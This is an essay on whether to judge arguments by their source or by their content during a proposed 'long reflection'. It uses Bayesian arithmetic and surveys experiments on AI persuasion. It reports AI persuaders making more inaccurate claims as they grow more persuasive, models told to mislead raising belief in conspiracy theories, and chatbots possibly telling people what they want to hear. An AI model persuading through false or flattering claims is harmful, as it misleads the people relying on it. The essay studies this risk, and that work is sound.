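# Judging arguments by their source or by their content during a long reflection

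## Two ways to judge an argument, and why a long reflection needs them

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity settles what it values before taking irreversible steps. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did most to make the idea known. In Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, it is the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, when the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss is low and stays low. The long reflection comes next, and humanity sets about achieving its potential only after that. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects the book's passages on this sequence.

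During the reflection, people would take the time to "reflect upon what we truly desire", a phrase of Ord's that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*. The Forum's reference entry, *Long reflection*, gives Ord's estimate that this would take "centuries (or more)". Any grand project to arrange the universe's resources according to humanity's present values should wait until the reflection is over. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave the smaller example of whether to preserve *Homo sapiens* as it is, let evolution continue, or direct the change with genetic engineering. He hopes that people will make that choice deliberately and carefully.

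Stocker criticizes the proposal in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asking whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, and use it to discover the best future. The Forum's entry raises a different concern, that measures to lower existential risk often close off options too, so it may make little sense to treat safety and reflection as two separate stages.

Once the reflection began, participants would have to listen to a great many arguments on subjects that none of them had fully mastered. Ord, quoted in *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism Toward Moral Discovery*, an essay on the site Human Progress, expects moral philosophy to play the central role and adds that the work would need insights from many disciplines. A writer in Prospect who agrees with MacAskill's approach wants a society that allows "the contest between different opinions to play out", and such a contest attracts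 people who want to win it. If the outcome will shape everything that comes after, anyone who already has a view about how the future should go has a strong reason to steer the discussion and would have centuries to try.

This makes it likely that participants would meet optimized persuasion, meaning messages that someone chose, or trained a system to produce, for their effect on listeners' beliefs, whether or not the messages are true. The persuader need not have bad intent. A sincere campaigner does this by trying ten versions of an appeal and sending out the one that moved the most people, and so does a developer who trains an AI system on listeners' approval. If advanced AI exists by then, it would help both the participants and everyone trying to sway them. Ord told the podcast that managing technology carefully would not be very hard if it were "a single player game", and that humanity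 is much less coherent than that. He was talking about the pace of technology, but the remark applies at least as well to the reflection.

### Trusting the speaker and checking the argument

A participant can protect herself against bad arguments in two ways, and almost everyone mixes them. With a source-based defence, she uses who produced an argument and how reliable that source has been to decide how much to believe it. With a content-based defence, she decides by examining the argument's premises, evidence and reasoning. A patient relies on the source if she takes a drug because a doctor with a good record recommends it, and on the content if she reads the trial report, checks the arithmetic and works out the benefit for herself.

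To trust a claim because of its source, a listener needs to know that it really comes from that source and that the source is reliable. Authentication establishes only where the claim comes from. A digital signature can prove that a letter came from the head of a university, so the reader knows whom to blame if the letter is wrong, but not whether it is true. The evidence for reliability is a track record, which is how often the source's past checkable statements proved right. Without authentication, a listener may know which sources deserve belief but can't tell whether a message came from one of them.

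Checking both authentication and track record can still miss a captured source. This is a trusted source that now serves someone else's aim while keeping its name and reputation. Its messages pass authentication because they come from the source. Its track record is genuine as well, but other people earned it, or the same people did before their aims changed.

### How far an assertion should move a listener

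Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, makes the cost of possible capture easy to calculate. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

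likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

A listener thinks a claim is 20% likely, and then a reliable speaker asserts it. Speakers this reliable assert such a claim 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of about 69%.

Now allow for capture. Let *c* be the chance that someone has captured the speaker, and suppose that a captured speaker asserts the claim regardless of the facts. The probability of hearing the assertion becomes:

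- if the claim is true: (1 − *c*) × 0.9 + *c*
- if the claim is false: (1 − *c*) × 0.1 + *c*

The calculation follows the form used by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, who averaged over the possibilities that a source is reliable and that it is not. Here, capture takes the place of unreliability. With a 10% chance of capture, the two probabilities are 0.91 and 0.19, the ratio falls from 9 to about 4.8, and the listener should end at about 55%.

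| Chance of capture | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 69% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 67% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 30% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

A reliable speaker's word is valuable because the speaker rarely asserts false claims. Even a small chance that the speaker has been captured, and no longer holds back from false claims, greatly raises the bottom of the fraction, which is the probability that the speaker would assert the claim if it were false. It barely changes the top, which is the probability that the speaker would assert the claim if it were true.

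The chance of capture, *c*, also limits how far a speaker's word can move a listener. Suppose that a speaker, unless captured, always asserts the claim when it is true and never when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by *c*, so a 10% chance of capture caps it at 10, and a listener who starts at 20% can reach only about 71%. Past some point, then, a longer track record adds very little, and only the estimate of *c* is worth improving. A track record is poor evidence about *c*, because a captor can let the source keep answering checkable questions correctly and use its credibility on one question that nobody can check, which leaves the record spotless.

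Forgery affects the calculation in the same way as capture. If there is a 10% chance that an impostor wrote the message, and the impostor would assert the claim whether or not it is true, belief again cannot rise above about 55%. Good authentication can bring the chance of forgery close to zero, but it does not change the chance of capture.

The rule also applies to a listener who ignores the speaker and inspects the argument. Her evidence is that the argument passed her inspection. Suppose she accepts 90% of the arguments for true claims and 10% of the arguments for false ones. An argument she accepts has a likelihood ratio of 9, so she moves from 20% to 69% as before. But a persuader might write twenty drafts, test them on a good model of her, and send whichever one gets through. If each draft for a false claim has an independent 10% chance of being accepted, the chance that she would accept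 at least one of the twenty is about 88%. For a true claim it is practically certain. The ratio falls to about 1.14, and she should move only from 20% to 22%. Persuasion experiments would have to measure how often real readers accept false arguments. This example shows only that a reader who is right about 90% of ordinary arguments may learn almost nothing from selected ones.

So the two defences fail for the same reason. Judging by source relies on reliable sources rarely asserting false claims, and judging by content relies on careful readers rarely failing to find the fault in a false claim. Capture of the sources makes the first event common, and optimized persuasion makes the second common.

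### When the argument makes the author irrelevant

Some people think we should judge an argument by its content rather than its source. The best-known version of this view is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. One fact screens off another if, once you know the first, learning the second wouldn't change your conclusion.

Yudkowsky starts with a listener named Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, flatly asserts something surprising about rocks, and Arthur gives the claim a 90% probability. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes, makes an equally surprising claim about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. In a second scenario, about physics, David supports a surprising statement with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie supports his with several leaps of faith. Each says this is the best case he can make. Arthur gives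 David's statement a 90% probability and Ernie's 10%.

The scenarios look alike until Arthur asks for more information. He gets full technical cases from Barry and Charles, finds them equally good, and checks the references. He asks David and Ernie for their credentials and finds them roughly equal. Yudkowsky argues that David should keep his great advantage over Ernie, while Barry should keep at best a minor one over Charles. Someone who knows only the authority still wants to hear the argument, but someone who knows the full argument has very little left to learn from the authority.

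Yudkowsky explains the difference with the example of a sprinkler and a sidewalk. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should think the sidewalk is slippery with probability 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is night changes nothing, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only through the sprinkler. He describes argument and authority as a similar chain, in which truth tends to produce good arguments and good arguments produce expert belief. Once someone knows the argument, the expert's belief doesn't change the probability of truth, so P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

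This holds only if Arthur can follow all of the technical argument. Otherwise, as Yudkowsky puts it, the arguments are "just impressive noises". Arthur must also hear every step and every piece of support that the speaker relied on. Yudkowsky adds that in practice no one can ignore authority altogether. A better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that a weaker one has missed, and hearing the evidence a speaker considered cannot reveal what the speaker left out. Some steps also rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. Strong arguments can still outweigh that small difference, and he notes that he once found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

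One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that the essay assumes the asymmetry it sets out to prove. He wrote that the same text, with a few words rearranged, would argue that authority screens off evidence, and that the scenarios only state what Yudkowsky already believes. According to him, the medieval scholastics thought that authority is what makes evidence count as evidence. Another reader replied that experts often change their beliefs when the evidence changes, but evidence never changes because experts have changed their beliefs, so causation runs from reality to evidence to experts.

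That answer seems right for experts who form their beliefs by looking at evidence. A persuader instead starts with the conclusion and searches for a convincing argument for it, so how good the argument seems to a listener depends on both the truth of the claim and the persuader's skill. Yudkowsky's own essay includes a case with this structure. Two dice are independent, but once someone announces their sum, learning that one shows a 6 changes what we should believe about the other. Similarly, a listener who has heard a convincing argument and then learns that a skilled persuader picked it from many should lower her belief in the claim, because the persuader's skill could also explain why it convinced her. The speaker's identity therefore matters again. In the earlier example, the same argument justifies a belief of 69% from an ordinary speaker and 22% from someone who tested twenty drafts.

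An argument's source stops mattering only if the listener can correctly check every premise and every step, because no valid argument leads from true premises to a false conclusion, however carefully someone selects the arguments. Otherwise, the listener may find no flaw in an argument that is unsound.

Several commenters doubted that many listeners close that gap. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that only a few rare technical fields offer full technical cases to audiences able to understand them, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people still tend to give authority too much credit where they can partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations are relevant that someone who tries to check them all alone will do worse than someone who tries to pick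 the right authority. Another reader imagined a high school student who finds no error in any step of a proof, until a mathematician glances at it and calls it invalid. Most people would believe the mathematician. In 2024, a commenter wrote that popular cranks do well partly because their audiences wrongly think they can judge the whole case, when a partial check can miss the one flaw that invalidates an argument.

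Another commenter argued that some judgments come from years of practice rather than from steps that anyone could write down, such as a professional clarinettist's view that one piece of music is better than another. He suspected that ethical judgments might be similar. If he is right, a participant in a long reflection could hear all of a wise person's stated argument and still lack most of what supports its conclusion.

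### Goldman's novice and two experts

If listeners often can't follow the whole argument, they need a way to choose whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice facing two putative experts who contradict each other. She has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use, and she lacks the time or ability to become an expert before she must decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought the novice could do better, and listed five kinds of evidence she might use.

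The first is the arguments the experts give, which Goldman says a novice can use in two ways. In direct argumentative justification, she becomes justified in believing the premises and that they support the conclusion, and so believes the conclusion. That is a content-based defence. In indirect argumentative justification, she watches how the experts argue and infers which of them knows more. That is a judgment about the source, with the argument as evidence. The other four are about the source: agreement from further experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about honest mistakes and ordinary bias, and the last column of the table extends his list to deliberate attack.

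| Goldman's evidence | Defence | How a persuader or captor could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the novice can assess for herself | Content | Selecting arguments whose flaw she will miss |
| How well each expert performs in argument | Source | Fluency and coaching |
| Agreement from other experts | Source | Many voices that repeat one |
| Appraisals and credentials | Source | Control of whoever grants them |
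| Interests and biases | Source | Hidden interests, or a bias the whole field shares |
| Past track record | Source | Accuracy wherever anyone can check |

Direct justification is hard for a novice to get because much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth she cannot determine from her own knowledge. The opposing expert will usually also dispute how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and she is poorly equipped to settle that dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, describes the same two routes, assessing the issue and assessing the people testifying. It agrees that the first is extremely unpromising for a novice, since experts by definition have a large advantage. It is also pessimistic about how often novices in such cases reach a better justified judgment.

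Performance in argument is a little easier to judge. If one expert always has a rebuttal and the other never does, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably take this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. Speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have both without knowing the subject. The legal scholar Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, adds that demeanour is an especially bad guide where it can be sold for a high price. Optimized persuasion makes this problem worse because it makes a convincing performance easy to produce.

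On agreement among experts, Goldman shows with Bayes' rule when a second opinion adds anything. Let X and Y both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint agreement is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y follows a guru, X, and believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y's agreement also adds no evidence if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's opinion adds weight only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake.

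Capture can produce the same dependence without any copying. If two speakers are as reliable as the one in the earlier example, judge independently and cannot be captured, hearing both moves a listener from 20% to about 95%. If each has a separate 10% chance of being captured, she should reach only about 85%. If there is instead a single 10% chance that one captor controls both, she should reach only about 66%, not much above the 55% she would reach from one of them alone. Counting trusted sources is useful to the extent that different people would have to fail or be captured for all the sources to be wrong.

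Goldman illustrates bias with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, against 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap alone doesn't prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund trials of drugs that already look promising, but it does show why a novice should ask who paid. An unfavourable report from a company's own trial is much more informative than a favourable one, because it is so rare. Bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for her to detect, because the experts she would ask about it have it too.

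Goldman says track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice usually can't judge an expert's answers when they are given, but she can check some of them later, because a statement that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see the answer. Similarly, a layperson can't say which treatment will fix a broken air conditioner, but she can see when it starts running again. A novice who finds that someone has repeatedly been right about such things in advance can infer that the person has some special way of knowing. Luck is a poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers.

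Goldman admits that novices can seldom look up these track records, and that a juror cannot investigate the witnesses. But a novice who has verified a few experts can extend some trust to the people they trained or vouch for, so a few checked records can help her judge many more people. This means that anyone who gains control of one of those first experts gains the trust passed on through that expert. The method also requires that the right answers eventually become known, which may never happen for moral claims.

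### How people combine the two

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner asked how people should combine an argument's source with its content, and how they actually do. On the first question, they showed that the reliability of the source and the strength of the message together determine a single likelihood ratio, so a listener needs no separate rule for sources. The two effects interact, so a doubtful source weakens strong evidence instead of subtracting a fixed amount of belief.

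One consequence is that doubt about a source limits how far its reports can raise a listener's belief, however strong the reported evidence. This limit is like the ceiling that capture imposes. In one plotted example, a claim starts at 50% and its source has a 60% chance of being reliable. As the reported evidence grows stronger, up to a likelihood ratio of nearly ten trillion, belief flattens out short of certainty. If the source, when unreliable, would assert anything, true or false, the ceiling is a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which gives a belief of 71%.

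Their first experiment tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. Ninety-seven sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues, such as one in which Dave says that a drug is safe because he has read that tests found no side effects. Depending on the version, Dave had read about one experiment or fifty, either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Dave's listener should be. Ratings were higher with the better source and with more experiments, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the Bayesian account predicts.

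In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that an energy drink called FIZZ would raise their energy levels, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from either an independent consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strong version described 36% glucose syrup, a new ingredient from Japanese laboratories, and tests showing that athletes ran 200 metres 6% faster. The weaker version relied on praise from sportspeople, and the very weak one on how the bubbles felt. As before, the effect of the source depended on the content. The weaker message changed beliefs significantly more when it came from the watchdog, but the source made no significant difference with the very weak or the strong message.

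Hahn and colleagues see no conflict between these results and their account, and they read them as evidence that people are sensitive to both source and content. With twenty people in each group and a trivial question, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result for the strong message is uncomfortable. The message was strong only because of figures that the students could not check and that anyone could have made up, yet those figures changed minds about as much when they came from a junk email as when they came from a watchdog.

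An argument's content can also affect how we judge its source. Hahn and colleagues mention work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann on how the content of a message should change a listener's opinion of the source. A new acquaintance seems more expert the more thorough and well organised their argument is. That inference is sensible between honest speakers, but it also lets a persuader with no track record build a reputation by making well-made arguments.

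## Unaided readers against AI persuaders

A listener who notices that anyone can produce a well-made argument may decide to stop being persuaded by such arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander did this for one subject, and explains why in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed so obviously right that he hardly looked for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and found them just as obviously right, as were the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds.

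Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks, some of them nearly as gifted. Each theory had seemed practically proven, but at least some had to be wrong because they contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to believe what archaeology professors believe. If someone now brings him a good argument against the mainstream view, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He adopted this source-based defence because he had tried judging the arguments by their content and failed.

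Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response, because if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, a listener's feeling of being convinced is no evidence of whether an argument is true.

Suppose, as before, that 90% of the arguments a listener hears for true claims convince her. The table shows how strongly her conviction supports a claim's truth as persuaders get better at arguing for false claims.

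| Arguments for false claims that convince her | Likelihood ratio | Belief once convinced, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

Persuaders may also get better at arguing for true claims, but that hardly helps her, because 90% of those claims already convince her and the share cannot pass 100%. The share of false claims that convince her has much more room to rise, so the ratio falls towards 1.

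Alexander reserves this refusal for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most cases. He also admits that people who never learn to distrust arguments, though more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, are the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Missing such discoveries would do much more harm in a long reflection, whose purpose is to let people revise their basic values. A participant who refuses every surprising argument will probably keep the values she started with.

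Sometimes the reader's starting view is the right one. One commenter on the essay, a law student, found while researching the history of eugenics that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*, only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. The commenter thinks Butler was wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so the commenter cannot tell whether his Catholicism, his temperament or luck led him to the right answer.

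### What makes an AI system persuasive

Experiments can show how far down that table AI persuaders have already pushed ordinary listeners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with AI systems built on 17 base models. The researchers told the system to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion by comparing their ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An AI system with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the persuaders had made, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

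The team varied the model's size, its instructions and its post-training, which is the further training developers give a model after its initial training on a large body of text.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the initial training | +1.6 | Higher, where post-training was the same |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
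| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | Lower in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | +0.4 | Not measured separately |

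The AI persuaded people by making many claims that someone could check, at least in principle. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the AI to use storytelling or moral appeals worked less well than telling it to supply information. Tailoring arguments to personal data did very little here, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way.

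About 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

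The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly better. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating the inaccuracy as a by-product of pressure to produce many supporting facts, which leads a model to run out of true ones or stop checking. This is still a problem for a listener who relies on content, because the false claims did not noticeably weaken the persuasion.

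### Expert humans and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

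The online workers moved listeners by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. AI moved them 8.2 points further than the workers did and 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they moved listeners by 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In a separate test, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21.

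The researchers suspected that the AI won by making more claims. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. So the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and shortened its messages to human length. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

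That result alone doesn't show that claims were responsible, because slower, shorter messages also give a listener more time to think of objections. Two other comparisons support the explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any remaining advantage of AI over humans. Both comparisons are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that moves a particular person, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

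If the last explanation is right, listeners judge an argument by how much of it there is. They weren't judging it by its accuracy. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims also made people feel they had learned a lot, as strongly as true ones did.

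In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on listeners had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A single conversation is therefore a weak way to settle anyone's values, but a persuader in a long reflection could have many.

### Whether truth has an advantage

These experiments can't show whether it is easier to argue for the truth, because most political positions have no agreed right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions that do have right answers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, visual or logical illusions, and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person paid to persuade them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model made by Anthropic.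 For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that the partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

They gave the answer Claude urged 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Much of that gap comes from what people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. A fairer test is how much persuasion changed the answers people would otherwise have given. The table shows this for Claude, the human persuaders, and DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model the researchers tested in a follow-up with partly different questions.

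| Persuader | Correct alone | Correct when it argued for the truth | Correct when it argued for the falsehood | Change in the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | Multiplied by 2.0, or divided by 1.9 |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | Multiplied by 1.5, or divided by 1.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | Multiplied by 1.7, or divided by 2.2 |

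Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the falsehood. Measured in odds, the two effects were about the same size. The figures are a little rough, since with two options the 82.4% accuracy and the 88.6% agreement should match. Someone whose partner argued for the truth half the time would have scored about 69%, slightly worse than someone working alone.

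The quiz takers learned to resist Claude's wrong answers. Their agreement with those answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, but their agreement with its right answers did not fall significantly. After they held on to a correct answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it, their overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. They caught one bad argument by its content and then drew a conclusion about the source, which they could do because they already knew many of the answers.

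Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 deliberately hard two-option questions, mainly in physics, probability and logic. The 123 undergraduates in their first experiment got only 49% right on their own. Each student then had five short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. In the last conversation, GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer to a question on which the student had been especially unsure, so it argued for the correct answer about half the time.

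It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% of the time when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, so being persuaded gave a student almost no evidence about whether the answer was right. This is the case in the bottom row of the first table, and it occurred with an ordinary commercial model in conversations that averaged about a minute. The students' confidence in their answers to these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

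True answers did better when students had firm opinions. In the first conversation, about a question the student had answered with great confidence, GPT-4.5 succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 61% with false ones. The gap was not statistically significant in a group this small, but it fits the pattern Jones and colleagues found across their four experiments. Truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident, and had none when a bare hint naming the answer replaced the conversation. Students resisted false arguments when they already had some knowledge to test them against, but without it they couldn't tell from the arguments which were false.

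Repeated exposure did not fix this. Participants who were not told the correct answers still followed an always-wrong assistant 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an always-right one. Participants relied more on the accurate assistant only when the researchers revealed the answers after each conversation, which gave them a track record to use.

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since people hold them strongly. In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and his collaborators showed that a conversation with GPT-4 could durably weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. According to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a later paper from the same group, leading models told to mislead people raised belief in conspiracy theories. In the same study, arguing against the theories moved people's private beliefs no further, on average, than arguing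 for them.

Truth did have some advantages in that study. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change people's minds by a very large amount. It also shifted what people were willing to post on social media about three times as far, even counting only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions. The researchers could undo the false beliefs that the models had created. They suggest that accurate bots may therefore win when they compete with inaccurate ones, but this is less reassuring for someone who hears only one bot.

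### Evidence that listeners follow reasons

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from the same group's *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which tested which parts of an anti-conspiracy conversation reduce belief. In two experiments with 2,193 US adults, each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and an AI system then argued against it. The researchers changed or removed one feature of the conversation at a time.

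In the first experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The drop did not detectably change when people were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, or when the AI tried only to inform. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

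Costello and colleagues conclude that relevant counterevidence, and not simply a fluent or friendly machine, changed these people's minds. They also halved the length of the AI's replies, which cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation without detectably weakening the effect. A rough calculation suggests that this mostly fits with the finding that the number of claims drives persuasion. In the contest with expert humans, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 removed about 30% of its effect. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers there assumed, a cut from 26 to 18 should remove only about 10%. That is roughly one point in the conspiracy experiment, which could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points.

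A more serious limit is that the evidence people follow may be false. When an AI cites a government agency's figure for how hot the steel in a burning building became, the participant usually can't check it during the conversation. The facts were on the AI's side because the experiment had it argue against the theories. When the group had AI systems argue for the theories, people moved about as far in the other direction. Listeners seem to weigh the evidence they are given fairly sensibly, so whoever selects it has a lot of power.

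*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a different kind of reassurance by comparing the influence of AI with that of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Pollsters record the citizens' opinions before and after. Many people accept this as a fair way for opinions to change, though it doesn't reveal the truth. In the study, 4,088 US participants each talked to one of six AI models about either travel or one of 12 topics from earlier polls. The 12 topics covered 65 policy proposals.

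Opinions that had risen in the deliberative polls also tended to rise after people discussed the topic with an AI, and opinions that had fallen tended to fall. The link was statistically significant for questions about both US politics and AI chatbots, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. All six models had similar effects. The polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the AI conversations did not. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than human opponents do.

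The researchers had asked these models to act as discussion partners, not to persuade anyone, so the results are little evidence about optimized persuasion. They do show that AI influence is not inherently harmful. Ordinary models that nobody has directed toward a conclusion seem to change people's views roughly as a careful discussion would. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to match the polls, since an AI could produce the same shifts in quite different ways.

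### The arithmetic of search

In all these experiments the listener heard whatever the persuader produced in the moment. A persuader with time could instead search for an argument that works, as in the earlier example of twenty drafts tested on a model of the reader. Let *q* be the chance that a particular judge wrongly accepts an unsound argument, and *n* the number of variants that the persuader tests. If every variant has the same chance of passing, independently of the others, then:

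P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly accepts only 1% of unsound arguments and a persuader tests 300 variants, the chance that at least one passes is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). The people in the experiments did far worse than this judge. Quiz takers gave Claude's wrong answer 46% of the time, and undergraduates accepted GPT-4.5's wrong answer 82% of the time on questions where they were unsure, even though no variants were tested.

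Suppose the same judge accepts 90% of sound arguments. When an ordinary argument passes her inspection, the likelihood ratio is 90, so her confidence should rise from 20% to about 96%. If she knows that the persuader searched through 300 variants, the ratio is about 1.05, so her confidence should rise only to about 21%.

A reader could try to become more careful, but the persuader can keep up by producing more variants of its argument. If each variant independently has a small probability *q* of persuading her, the persuader needs roughly 3 ÷ *q* variants for a 95% chance of success.

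| Unsound arguments that the judge accepts | Variants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Each time the judge becomes ten times more reliable, the persuader must test ten times as many variants. A person might need years of study to improve that much, while the persuader only needs more computing time.

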